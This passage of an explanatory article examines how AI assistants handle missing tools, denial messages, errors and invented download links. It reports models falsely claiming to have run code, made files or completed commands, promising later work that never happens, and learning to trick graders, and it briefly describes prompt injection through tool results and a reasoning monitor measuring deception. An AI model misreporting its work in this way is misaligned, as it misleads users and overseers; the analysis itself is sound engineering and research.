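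Anthropic also instructs the model to treat searching as free, although each search adds a round trip and the definitions it loads count as input tokens. Sun and colleagues found that models told to treat tools as expensive also skipped calls they needed, so an operator worried about false denials has good reason to tell the model that searching is free.

The rule can't change $r$. If the search misses an available tool, a model that follows the rule exactly will still wrongly deny having the ability, even though it searched. Under the April wording, the search confirms that no matching tool exists, but an empty list doesn't prove that. The October wording, "returns no match", is closer to what an empty list shows. Anthropic published no figures with either version on how often Claude searched or wrongly denied an ability, so the size of the effect is unknown.

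### Whether the rule survives in later prompts

Anthropic's published prompts for some newer models don't include the instruction to search before denying a capability. It is missing from Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian page for a model released in June. It is also missing from the original Claude Opus 5 prompt, dated 24 July, in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), and from the revisions of 30 October and 9 November in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026). So on the same day in November, Anthropic's archive had the instruction for Opus 4.7 but not for Opus 5.

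One explanation is that the newer models search without a reminder. Another is that the rule moved to a part of the prompt that Anthropic doesn't publish. Willison made a guess like the first about why Anthropic dropped a different instruction, against writing actions between asterisks, when it moved from Opus 4.6 to 4.7.

There is some evidence for unpublished parts of the system prompt. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) reports that the published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer mentions a tool for ending conversations. When Willison asked the model about that tool, it described detailed rules for using it. It attributed them to blocks of text that the application adds after the core prompt, depending on which features are on, including blocks for past chats, web search and file creation. The model's account of its own prompt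 is not proof, but the detailed rules must have had some source, and instructions for tool search would fit naturally in such a block.

The archive therefore shows when Anthropic published a rule, but can't show that the rule has been dropped. It also covers only Claude's website and mobile apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the updates don't apply to the API, which developers use to build their own products. Developers who defer tools there have no such rule unless they write one.

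### Statements that outlive the facts

A prompt can also omit or misdescribe a capability because nobody has updated it. The April prompt for Opus 4.7 calls it Anthropic's "most advanced and intelligent" model. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, whose prompt described it as the most intelligent generally available model. The archive shows no correction to the Opus 4.7 prompt until 30 October, 143 days later. Until then, if the published text was the text in use, a user who asked Opus 4.7 which Claude model was strongest could get a confident wrong answer based on the prompt.

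This statement is about a product line, but descriptions of tool capabilities go out of date in the same way. The October revision for Opus 4.7 mentions a voice mode and a sidebar for Google Workspace that the April text leaves out. The archive doesn't record when each feature reached users, so we can't tell whether users had either one before the prompt mentioned it, or for how long.

Anthropic limits the damage from an outdated list with a disclaimer. According to the April text, Claude has no access to product documentation, and details may have changed since the last edit. If a user asks about message limits or how to do something in the app, Claude should say that it doesn't know and give the address of the support site. This is less useful than a correct answer, but it doesn't turn the user away from a feature that exists.

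Some statements are true only under certain settings. For example, users can switch web search on and off in Claude's apps. Under the passage on children's medicines in the October prompt for Opus 4.7, Claude uses web search to find the product's label if search is available, and otherwise gives no dose from memory. The passage on recent events has no such condition. Under it, Claude gives its older information and points the user to web search. If Claude followed this literally with search switched on, it would send the user to do something it could do itself. The unpublished search instructions may well override this passage, but a conditional version would be correct under either setting and need no override.

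### When a tool arrives after the denial

The set of available tools may also grow during a conversation. Claude listed 23 tools for Willison, including `search_mcp_registry` and `suggest_connectors`. Their names suggest that the chat product can look for and propose services the user hasn't connected yet.

In the earlier example of the dentist's appointment, the user makes her request, the model searches for `calendar`, the server returns an empty list, and the model correctly replies that it has no access to her calendar. She then connects her calendar and repeats the request. The prompt still contains the model's earlier denial. It also contains the empty search result, because Anthropic requires developers to pass search results back unchanged.

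If the new tool is deferred, its definition is not in the prompt. Everything the model can read about calendars then suggests that it has no calendar tool, and nothing in its context shows the change unless the user mentions it. The April rule may not help, because the model has already run a search that found nothing and the rule doesn't require another. If the application loads the full definition, the prompt contains evidence against the model's earlier denial, but the model still has to give the definition more weight than that denial.

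This account follows from how the messages fit together, not from an experiment, and it predicts that false denials will last longer with deferred tools than with loaded ones. The nearest measurement is Paturi and colleagues' finding that an earlier successful tool call restored many answers for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. This shows that earlier events in a conversation can change what these models will answer, but the study didn't test an earlier denial.

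Anthropic's prompts already address a related problem. Users can switch between Claude models mid-conversation, so earlier replies may name a different model or knowledge cutoff. The October prompt for Opus 4.7 explains that such replies may have been accurate when they were written. It has no similar sentence explaining that an earlier "I don't have access" may have been true then but false now. An operator whose users can connect services during a chat could add one, and could also tell the model to search again whenever a user repeats a request it has turned down.

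## Denial messages and errors as instructions

Unlike a missing tool definition, a denial message is an explicit statement that a tool is disabled, a call was blocked or an action is not permitted. The model can't inspect the settings behind the message, so it generally accepts the statement as a fact about the deployment and repeats it to the user.

In an example from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a weather lookup fails and returns "ConnectionError: the weather service API is not available (HTTP 500)". Claude apologizes, explains that the service is unavailable, and adds "Please try again later." The error doesn't include that advice. Claude infers it from the cause, which is reasonable because HTTP 500 is the standard code for a server fault. But if a host application used "not available" for a lookup that an administrator had forbidden, the user could get the same advice, and trying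 again later would never work.

### Five causes behind one vague message

Suppose an assistant tries to add a dentist's appointment to a user's calendar and gets back only "Calendar unavailable". At least five situations could produce that message, and the assistant should reply differently in each.

| What happened | What the model should tell the user | May it retry? | What else it may offer |
|---|---|---|---|
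| The deployment has no calendar tool | This product can't add calendar events | No | The event details as text to copy |
| The user switched the tool off | Calendar access is off, and where to switch it on | Once she has switched it on | Help that doesn't need the calendar |
| An administrator switched the tool off | Her organization has switched calendar access off, and whom to ask | Once the administrator has switched it on | Help that the organization's rules allow |
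| A person or a rule blocked this call only | This event is not in the calendar, and the reason if the message gives one | Not the same call, unless whoever blocked it now approves it | A corrected event for her to approve |
| The calendar service is failing for now | The event is not saved yet, and the fault seems temporary | Yes, a limited number of times | Another tool that she has already allowed for this purpose |

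In the first case, the model should check that the tool is absent, because an "unknown tool" error can also mean that the model misspelled the name or hasn't yet loaded a deferred tool.

When a user or an administrator has switched a tool off, the model should respect the purpose of that decision as well as its literal terms. A user who turns memory off for privacy would not want the assistant to save her details in a file instead, though it can still use what she has told it for the rest of the conversation. A user's decision differs from an administrator's mainly in who can reverse it, and the user needs to know who that is.

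A model can easily mistake a block on a single call for a block on the whole tool. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. If a user rejects a calendar event because the date is wrong, the model should ask her for the right date. But if the denial message is something like "Calendar access denied", the model may stop using the calendar altogether, since the message stays in the conversation history. The specification's examples of errors don't include a person declining a call, so the developer of the host application has to write this message.

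Only a temporary failure justifies repeating the same call unchanged, and often the software can do this before the model or the user sees an error. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, retries transient failures up to 10 times, with growing waits, before it shows an error. Adobe also advises developers to retry with growing waits when an outside service fails, but to correct the input when the request itself was wrong. A model should be more careful about retrying actions than lookups. If a payment call times out, the payment may have gone through, so the model should check before trying again.

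A tool can fail for several reasons. Anthropic's web search tool has separate error codes for too many requests, an invalid query, a query that is too long, a used-up search allowance and an internal fault. A shorter query fixes only one of these problems. If a developer reduced all five codes to "search failed", the model would have to guess which remedy to try.

### The ChatGPT memory notice

A real example of a denial message comes from ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI introduced in February 2024. Willison (2024), in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, found that the model saves memories by sending them to a tool called `bio`. *System Prompt of ChatGPT*, a user's collection of the product's prompts, has the same tool description in a copy dated 20 February 2024. A copy dated 3 October 2024 instead has a three-sentence notice that the tool "is disabled", with instructions not to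 message it and to politely direct users who want something remembered to Settings > Personalization > Memory, where they can turn the feature on.

OpenAI did not publish this text. The collection's author got the prompts by asking ChatGPT to repeat them, and a model can misquote its prompt. However, *ChatGPT System Prompt*, another user's copy from the GPT-5 period, contains the same notice word for word, including a missing space between the second and third sentences. The surrounding prompt is different, so the second user probably didn't copy the first.

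The notice works well when the user has switched memory off. It prevents a call that would fail, attributes the denial to a setting, and gives the steps to change it. If the notice had only its first two sentences, the model might tell the user that it can't remember things between conversations, without mentioning that she could turn memory on in a few seconds. The steps are still accurate, since OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, gives the same ones.

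The Python tool's description in the October copy contains another denial message: internet access "for this session is disabled", and web requests will fail. It includes no remedy, presumably because users can't change the setting. It's less clear what "this session" covers. The same prompt gives the model a separate browser tool, so if the model took the phrase to mean the whole conversation, it would wrongly tell the user that it can't look anything up.

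The memory notice assumes that the user can turn the feature on, but OpenAI's help pages describe several situations in which she can't:

- In a company workspace, according to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*, members can turn memory off for themselves, but the workspace owner controls whether it is available at all. A member who finds a memory setting unavailable has to contact an administrator.
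- On a linked teen account, a parent or guardian can manage memory.
- A temporary chat never creates memories, even with personalization on. The user could follow the steps and find that memory is already on.
- The controls vary by plan, region and platform, so the setting may not appear at all.

Administrators have had control over memory since the feature was introduced. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), AI Singapore's repost of OpenAI's original announcement, states that Enterprise account owners can turn memory off for their whole organization.

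If ChatGPT received the October notice in a workspace where the owner had turned memory off, it would send an employee to a setting she can't change. This is an inference from the notice and the help pages, not a documented failure. The extracted prompts don't record why memory was off, and OpenAI may use different wording for workspaces. An operator can avoid the problem by having the host application, which usually has access to the account's settings, choose a message that matches the cause. If the application can't determine the cause, it can still accurately say that memory is off, that the user can check her settings, and that an administrator may control the option if it is missing.

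### Which errors reach the model

Even a carefully worded denial can help the model only if the host application passes it on. The Model Context Protocol has two kinds of error. A protocol error replaces the result and consists of a numeric code and a short message, such as −32602 and "Unknown tool". An execution error arrives as an ordinary tool result, with explanatory text and the flag `isError: true`.

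Host applications may keep protocol errors from the model. *Errors*, the Model Context Protocol's documentation for its TypeScript toolkit, describes a protocol error as a response "the model never sees". Server developers are safest assuming that the model will not receive anything they put in a protocol error.

*Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), the proposal for a 2025 change to the standard, uses the example of a flight-booking tool that rejects dates in the past. The tool's parameter list can require the format dd/mm/yyyy but not a future date. The older specification was ambiguous about which kind of error to use, so a server might return a protocol error reading "Invalid params", and the model received no explanation. According to the proposal, Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, typically sent a date in 2024 and repeated the same failed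 call three times.

Under the new rule, the server returns an execution error with the current date and the requirement that dates be in the future, so the model can choose a valid date. The proposal includes a prediction that more tasks will succeed, but no measurements. The prediction is plausible for mistakes like this one, because a model without access to today's date has little chance of guessing what was wrong.

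The specification counts "business logic errors" as execution errors, and a refusal based on an account's permissions seems to fit that category. An execution error gives the model a reason it can pass on to the user. The protocol's documentation also recommends returning an execution error when stored data has expired. For example, if a shopping basket lasts 24 hours and the model tries to add an item on the third day, the error should report that the basket has expired so that the model can create a new one.

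Servers can also hide a tool from callers who don't have permission to use it. This saves space in the prompt and prevents calls that would fail. But the model then can't distinguish a tool that an administrator has turned off from one the product lacks, and it may tell an employee that the product can't do something her administrator could switch on. The `bio` notice avoids this by keeping the tool's name and status in the prompt. An operator who wants users to ask for access should do the same, which adds a sentence or two to each prompt.

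### Facts in the tool result, instructions elsewhere

The `bio` notice appears in the system prompt, where models normally receive instructions. A denial inside a tool result is less trusted, because tool results often contain text from strangers, such as web pages and emails, and an attacker can hide commands there (prompt injection). Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* says that Claude is trained to treat instructions in tool results as potentially untrusted. If developers put their own instructions there, Claude may refuse to act on the result or ask the user to confirm them.

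Anthropic advises developers to put only data in the tool result and send instructions separately. Developers can put the instructions in a user message after the result or, with Claude Opus 4.8 and later models, in a system message added partway through the conversation.

Suppose an assistant tries to add an event to a colleague's calendar, which the user is allowed only to read. Here are two possible tool results, both constructed:

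```
Event not created. Apologize to the user, do not try again,
and recommend the Business plan.
```

```
Event not created. This account can read this calendar but
cannot change it. The calendar's owner controls this permission.
```

The first result consists almost entirely of commands, and one of them promotes a product, as an injected instruction might. If Claude ignores the commands, nothing else in the result explains the failure. The second result gives the outcome, the cause and the person who can change the permission. The operator can put any instruction about what to do next in the system prompt, such as offering to draft a message to the calendar's owner.

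Another piece of Anthropic's advice seems to conflict with this. *Handle tool calls* recommends error messages that include what Claude should try next, such as "Rate limit exceeded. Retry after 60 seconds." The second sentence of that message is an instruction in a tool result. The conflict is probably small, because the instruction concerns only the call that failed and a developer can easily reword it as a fact, such as "The limit resets in 60 seconds." Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude distrusts either kind of sentence, but the factual version follows both pieces of advice.

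A denial message worded as a fact can still be false, because an attacker who can write to a tool result could insert a claim that a tool is disabled. If the host application keeps its own record of permissions, it should generate denial messages from that record rather than from an outside server's text.

### How people judge denials

Research on how users react to denials began with simpler chatbots. Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, ran two studies, one on requests that a model couldn't fulfil for technical reasons and one on requests that policy ruled out. They compared four styles of denial: brief with no reason, factual, diverting the user to something else, and opinionated. Participants found the brief denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

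Later work supports part of this. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate 3,840 replies to potentially harmful requests. Participants again rated flat refusals worst, and rated refusals with an explanation higher, particularly for transparency. But the kind of refusal they liked best was a deliberately vague answer that gave general information without disclosing that anything was withheld. It lowered positive ratings by less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

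Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' replies. Normal replies won 36% of the time, refusals on technical grounds 16% and refusals on ethical grounds 8%. Users may therefore mind a refusal less when the model says it is unable to help than when it says it is unwilling. However, the two kinds of refusal were replies to different requests, so this wasn't a controlled comparison.

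None of this research tested whether the reason for a denial was true. Pasch's technical category would include a false denial that sounded technical. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, likewise class a refusal as "capacity-based" if the model claims to lack an ability or a tool, and as "policy-based" if it cites rules. They chose these categories partly because the reason a model gives affects whom the user holds responsible. If an administrator has blocked a tool but the model is told it is "unavailable", the model is likely to report a lack of capacity, and the user will blame the product when she should ask her administrator.

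The ratings support giving users a reason and an alternative, but they are weak evidence that tools should give vague answers. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study judged each reply immediately and didn't depend on it for anything. A user who gets a friendly, evasive reply about her dentist's appointment may be satisfied at first and then miss the appointment.

### Withholding a reason without giving a false one

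Some operators prefer vague denial messages because they reveal less. A detailed error can expose the names of internal systems, another customer's data or the exact rule that triggers a fraud check. A model may repeat anything it receives, so an operator can't count on it to keep such details from the user.

But an operator can withhold a reason without stating a false one. Model Context Protocol's *Handling errors*, the documentation for its Python toolkit, describes this approach for tool crashes. The model is told only that the call failed, which is true, and the full technical details go to the developer's log.

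A permission denial can keep its reason confidential without being false. Suppose a confidential fraud rule stops a bank's assistant from making a transfer. "The service is temporarily down" hides the rule but is false, and may lead the model to retry the transfer or tell the customer to come back in an hour. "This transfer was not approved, and support can review it" also hides the rule, but the model and the customer can still learn what they need to know, which is that the transfer didn't happen, that waiting won't help and that someone can look into it.

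Sometimes even the existence of a block is sensitive. If the assistant tells a user that she lacks permission to open a private file, she learns that the file exists. The assistant can avoid revealing this without lying by saying "No file with that name is available to this account," which is true whether the file is private or doesn't exist.

Vague messages also create a security risk. A model that can't tell a deliberate block from a brief fault has no reason to stop trying, and it may look for another way to complete the task or invent a result. A message that marks the block as deliberate makes the limit clear, even if it doesn't give the reason.

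## Invented links, files and results

When a tool call fails or the right tool was never available, the model still has to reply, and it may write as if it had done the work rather than say it can't. Download links are the clearest example, because a real link and an invented one can look identical until the user clicks.

### How a ChatGPT download link works

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to turn her list of expenses into a spreadsheet. The model calls its Python tool with code that saves the file as `/mnt/data/expenses.xlsx`. That folder is on a temporary machine run by the provider, not on the user's computer. The model then writes a link in its reply:

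```
[Download the spreadsheet](sandbox:/mnt/data/expenses.xlsx)
```

The words in square brackets are the label, and the rest is the address. A browser can't open an address that begins with `sandbox:`, so ChatGPT's interface has to recognize it, fetch the file from the temporary machine and pass it to the browser as a download.

A file is created only when code runs, but the model can write a link to it whether or not that happened, because a link is ordinary text. The link to a file that doesn't exist can be identical to a working one.

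Developers who use a similar tool through OpenAI's API receive files differently. According to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, the model's message arrives with annotations that give each file's ID and the ID of its container (the temporary machine that holds it). In OpenAI's example, the reply describes a color histogram and contains no link. The developer's software has to read the annotation and build a download link from it. If the model writes a `sandbox:` link here, it won't work even when the file exists, unless the developer has written code to handle it.

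### Four causes of a dead link

| What went wrong | Does the file exist? | Evidence that would identify the cause | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrote a link without making a file | It never did | No code ran, or the code saved nothing | Making the file |
| The file expired | Not any more | The container has expired | Making the file again and downloading it promptly |
| The interface or API client can't open the link | Yes | The file is in the container, and another client can fetch it | Using the other client, or repairing this one |
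| The service had an outage | Usually | Downloads fail for many users at once | Waiting |

OpenAI's API containers expire after 20 minutes without use, and OpenAI then permanently discards their data, including any spreadsheet the code saved there. ChatGPT's limit may differ. After the file is gone, the conversation still contains the code, its successful result and the link. If the user complains that the link doesn't work, everything the model can read suggests that the file is still there, so it may offer the same link again when it should rerun the code.

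Faults in the interface can look just like invented links. In the thread *Issue with PDF Download Link in ChatGPT*, Wholetruth posted a `sandbox:` link to a PDF, and the link did nothing in any browser. Another user found that downloads worked in a browser but not in the app. A space in a file name can also break a link, because Markdown, the notation in which models write links, usually allows spaces in an address only inside angle brackets. A file called `budget 2026.xlsx` may therefore leave the user with text she can't click.

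Downloads may also fail because a developer's software is outdated. OpenAI's *Assistants Code Interpreter* gives 26 August 2026 as the shutdown date for an older interface to the tool. A product still using that interface would have lost its downloads that day, though the model's replies would not have changed.

### What user reports can establish

Users on OpenAI's developer forum often describe these symptoms, but seldom with enough detail to identify the cause. The first post in *Sandbox Downloads Broken for Over a Month* reports that every `sandbox:` link had failed for weeks, across browsers, devices, networks and file types. A failure that broad suggests a fault in the service. But another user in the thread had returned from a two-week vacation to the message "Code interpreter session expired", which an expired file would produce. Both believed they had the same problem. OpenAI didn't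 confirm a cause in the thread, but this means little because, as one reply points out, the ChatGPT team doesn't monitor the forum.

In Wholetruth's thread, a user who couldn't download a ZIP file of 12 invoices asked the assistant to diagnose the problem. The assistant replied that its environment had reset and deleted the files. It then made them again and produced a link that worked. The explanation is plausible, but the working link doesn't confirm it, because making the invoices again would also have solved the problem if the first ZIP file had never existed.

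The same request could also get an invented link at first and a real one later, after the model's tools change. When a user in *After having ChatGPT create an excel file for me* asked why a link didn't work, another replied that ChatGPT had no access to Google Drive and had made up the link. About two months later, a participant wrote that the feature hadn't existed at the time of the earlier post, but that ChatGPT should now be able to make Excel files with Advanced Data Analysis, which runs code.

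A developer's report, *O3 / o4-mini unable to output files with Code Interpreter tool*, has better evidence because the developer checked more than what the interface displayed. The two OpenAI models replied that they had saved a document at `/mnt/data/sample.docx`, but the annotations and the container's file list were both empty. This happened "about 99% of the time", while GPT-4.1 consistently returned file IDs. The missing link was therefore not just a display problem. Either the models reported a file they hadn't made, or OpenAI's platform failed to record it. The code the models ran, if any, would help show which.

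The most explicit account of invention is a long ChatGPT reply reproduced in a user's post, *ChatGPT unable to create files or download links or images*. ChatGPT wrote that the WeTransfer, Google Drive and OneDrive links it had given "were simulated" and that no files existed. This is probably correct, since ChatGPT also wrote that the platform had no direct access to those services. But a model has no private record of why it wrote something, so its explanation is weak evidence about the cause.

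The same reply claims that ChatGPT had no way to hand over the files. Other users have downloaded files from ChatGPT, so unless this user's plan or settings prevented it, the assistant made a new false claim while correcting the invented substitute.

### A habit carried over from training

Models likely invent `sandbox:` links because they learned the format with one set of tools and repeat it where those tools are absent. In training, the model saves files under `/mnt/data` and writes matching links, and these replies earn high scores. When a user in another deployment asks for a file in similar words, the conversation resembles the ones in training, so the model writes a link.

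Some of OpenAI's documentation fits this account. The Python tool description used in training gpt-oss gives `/mnt/data` as the place for user files. In the API, developers call the tool Code Interpreter, but the model's name for it is "the python tool", which OpenAI recommends using in prompts because it is the most explicit. Models evidently learn particular names and paths in training, though OpenAI adds that they usually understand the other name too, so they aren't limited to the one they learned. The documentation supports only this first step of the explanation, because it isn't evidence that models invent links.

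OpenAI (2025) describes o3 as a model that uses tools during its reasoning, for example by running Python to analyze data. In April 2025 the research group Transluce published a study in which a prerelease version of o3 claimed to have taken actions it hadn't, such as running Python code when it had no tool to do so. A model that had often run code in training would be likely to make this false claim.

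But a different cause could produce the same behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that models may learn to trick fallible graders because doing so earns a high reward. If a grader can't tell whether code ran, "I ran the code and got 42" may score better than an honest guess. On this account, the model has learned to claim completed work because such claims are rewarded, which would lead to false claims about many kinds of action, including ones it never practiced.

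*Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) provides more direct evidence that habits from training can override a tool definition. Ronacher investigated why newer Claude models made faulty calls to the edit tool in Pi, a coding assistant. The tool takes a list of edits, each with the old text and its replacement. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added parameters that the schema doesn't contain, such as `requireUnique` or `oldText2`, and Pi rejected the calls. Older Claude models didn't do this. When Ronacher continued one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time, and removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved that rate.

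Ronacher hypothesizes that Anthropic trained the newer models with Claude Code or something similar. Claude Code's edit tool has one optional extra parameter, and its software silently discards parameters it doesn't recognize, so a model could add a stray one in training and still get full credit. With Pi's tool, the model would then still tend to add an extra parameter, but with no learned name for it, it would generate an invented one. This would explain why he saw many different names rather than one consistent mistake.

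Ronacher's case is only partly like invented links. In the calls he inspected, the edits were correct, and the models had only added a detail to a real action. The fault didn't appear in a new conversation with a simple request. Anthropic's strict mode removed the fault in his runs, but it can't do the same for a link in an ordinary reply, which has no schema to enforce.

Habits learned from using tools also can't explain the WeTransfer links, because the assistant had no WeTransfer tool. The model more likely imitated human writing, in which people who offer to send large files often follow up with a link.

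A model can also invent results for a tool it does have. TrentTompkins, in *Critical "Execution Hallucination" in Gemini API Shell-Tool Integration*, gave Gemini 1.5 a function that runs commands on a Windows computer. The model used it to open the calculator, but with more complex commands, such as database updates, it claimed success when the program's log showed no call. This is one user's report about a model that Google has since deprecated, but the log makes it stronger evidence than most of the forum posts about links.

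To test whether the links come from a carried-over habit, researchers could make the same file request in three deployments: one with OpenAI's usual Python tool, one with a tool that saves to a different folder and displays a button, and one with no tool. If the habit is the cause, `sandbox:/mnt/data` links should appear in all three. If the model is only trying to seem successful, it should make false claims in the third deployment but have little reason to use that particular path.

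### Training that increases invention

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, measured how often models invent tool use and how training changes the rate. They chose 296 tools and wrote requests that no model could fulfil without them. In one setting, the model had no tools, and the user asked for one by name, as in "Please use the get_restaurant_address tool". In the other, the model had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather, and the user described the task without naming a tool. The correct reply to these requests was "I can't do that", unlike for the general-knowledge questions in Paturi and colleagues' study. Another language model judged whether each reply invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

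They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to use tools. The data and settings were the same, but one version called tools directly while the other had to write out its reasoning first. Finally, they tried two remedies on the reasoning version.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Failures, no tool | Failures, irrelevant tool | Score on ordinary tool tasks |
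|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| Reasoning version with a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Reasoning version with further training on honest replies | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The paper associates the rise from 34.8% to 90.2% most closely with reasoning itself, but the comparison can't quite establish that because the reasoning version also became much better at ordinary tool tasks. It may have learned to use tools more thoroughly.

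The test settings also have weaknesses. In the first, the user implies that the tool exists, so some failures may come from the model believing her. In the second, a call to the irrelevant tool counts as a failure even when the model invents nothing. The prompt for reasoning models in that setting also told them to think and then make function calls, which may account for part of the 100% result.

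One result suggests that the carried-over habit is not the complete explanation. When Yin and colleagues trained the same model only on school-level maths problems, without tools, its failure rates still rose in both settings. They interpret this to mean that the training rewards confident chains of reasoning and makes the model more inclined to fill gaps with plausible content. If so, this general tendency would determine how often the model invents something, and practice with a particular tool would determine the form the invention takes.

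The effect is less clear in models with a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off. With no tools available, failures rose from 4.1% to 5.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 5.1% to 8.8% for Qwen3-32B when the mode was switched on. These differences amount to four and 11 replies out of 296, and chance could produce either. With an irrelevant tool, Qwen3-8B's failure rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%, which is well beyond chance, but Qwen3-32B's rose only from 46.6% to 50.7%.

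The warning in the prompt was "You must not use any tools that are not explicitly provided to you." It prevented failure in only about eight more replies out of 296, again a difference that chance could explain. It also gives the model no alternative, whereas Paturi and colleagues tested a scope instruction telling models to answer from their own knowledge. A warning might work better if it also told the model to name the missing tool and offer what it could do, but Yin and colleagues didn't test one.

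Further training worked better. The researchers trained the model on pairs of replies, one honest and one invented, to prefer the honest one. To keep it from becoming too cautious, they included pairs in which the tool was available and the better reply used it. Failures fell substantially, but so did the score on ordinary tasks. The paper concludes that reducing invention "unavoidably degrades utility". One method applied to one small model can't support such a general claim, and OpenAI's results with much larger models suggest otherwise.

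### Broken tools in newer models

While training gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, OpenAI gave it tasks that it couldn't complete and rewarded it for admitting this. Some coding tasks required network access or hardware that the model didn't have. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the browsing tool, made it return errors or removed an image that the question was about. OpenAI then compared the model with o3 by counting the replies in which each misrepresented its actions or reasoning.

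| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

The new model was also more capable, so a model can become more honest about failed tools without losing ability. However, the tests closely resemble the training tasks, and a model may learn to recognize a disabled browser without becoming more honest about a missing calendar. OpenAI also checked a wider range of conversations, representative of real use, with a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. In OpenAI's own check, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and it caught 84% of deceptive cases. These figures include all kinds of deception, even minor ones, so the share of replies with an invented file or action is smaller.

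Anthropic has run a similar test with missing tools. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the share of these requests in which each model invented nothing. It was 35.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, 26.0% for its successor, Opus 4.6, and 84.8% for Mythos Preview. Earlier models often wrote a fake tool call followed by a fake result, while Mythos Preview more typically said that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. Mythos Preview invented nothing in 93.8% of requests that referred to a missing attachment or contained an unfilled placeholder.

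OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests of more recent models. One uses coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonest replies and counts false claims about completed actions, tool access, verification or ongoing background work. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, made such claims at four times Astra's rate. The other gives the model a question that normally requires a web search, but no working search tool, and counts final replies that don't acknowledge the lack of one. Sol gave such replies at ten times Astra's rate.

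OpenAI ran the tests behind both ratios at the models' maximum reasoning effort and without the standard prompt it uses in its own products to discourage this kind of deception. The results may therefore overstate how often ChatGPT users encounter the problem, but they are closer to what a developer would see when building on the API without such a prompt.

In its latest audit, Anthropic also found Claude Mythos 5.1 less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs or to claim falsely that it had completed a task. These companies are testing their own models, and their tests differ too much to compare results between companies. But each company's newest models invent much less than its models from a year or two ago, although they still invent some things.

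### Promises of later delivery

Some invented substitutes don't include a link. In the thread about simulated links, one user describes waiting for emails that never arrived, and ChatGPT offered another user a Git repository (an online folder for code) that it couldn't deliver.

A chat model generates text only while the host application is processing a request. After the reply ends, no work continues unless the host has started a separate process, such as a scheduled task. If the model writes "I'll have the report ready in an hour" and the host has started nothing, there will be no report an hour later. When the user asks how it's going, the host sends the model the conversation, including its earlier promise. The reply most consistent with that promise is a progress report, so the model may say the work is nearly finished.

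People often promise to do work later, and models learn from text that contains these promises. Unlike the model, a person can keep working after sending a message. A user who is used to this has no particular reason to doubt the model's promise and, unlike with a dead link, she may lose hours before she discovers the problem.

An operator could forbid all promises of later work, but this would understate what some products can do. In September 2026 OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about dots, which are always-on agents that run on that model. The same sentence from the same model could be true in a dot and false in an ordinary chat. It is better to let the model promise later work only when a tool has confirmed that the work is under way, with a result such as this constructed one:

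```
Export started as job 4417. The app will notify the user
when the file is ready.
```

The model can safely repeat this result. If the user asks about progress, it should check the job's status before answering. Without a result like this, the model should do the work in the current reply or tell the user that it can't continue after the reply ends.

### Links made by the host application

The surest way to prevent dead links is to have the host application create and check every link, so that the model only refers to it. For a file made by code, the host would take these steps:

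1. List the files in the container after the code runs. LiteLLM, a gateway to various companies' models, provides sample code that lists a container's files and downloads each one. OpenAI's *Containers* shows that the API also reports a container's status, when it was last active and when it expires.
2. Copy new files to the operator's own storage, as OpenAI recommends, so that they outlast the container.
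3. Check that each copy opens, has the expected type and is available to this user.
4. Display a download button that points to the copy.
5. Tell the model what the user will see.

For the last step, in the `run_python` example from the first section, the host could return one of these results:

```
Saved expenses.xlsx (14 KB). The user will see a download
button for this file under the reply.
```

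```
The code ran without errors but saved no files to /outputs.
The user will not see a download button.
```

Code can run without errors and still save nothing, or save the file in the wrong folder. A model that receives only "success" may reasonably assume that the spreadsheet is ready. With the fuller message in the second result, it can correct the code before it replies.

The steps can happen in this order only when the host runs the code. With OpenAI's hosted tool, the annotations come with the model's message, so the host receives them only after the model has described the files. If the reply mentions a spreadsheet but has no annotation, the host can check the container, then either ask the model to try again or show a notice that no file is attached.

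The host should also handle links that the model writes anyway. It can remove every `sandbox:` address and display its own button instead. A user may have pasted a real WeTransfer link and asked about it, so the host can compare each file-sharing link with the addresses in the user's messages and the tool results, and withhold only those that appear in neither. An operator can also monitor live use for dead links.

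An operator that copies the files has to store users' documents, protect them and eventually delete them. If the copies last 30 days, the button should show the expiry date. Otherwise the links will still stop working without warning, after a month instead of 20 minutes.

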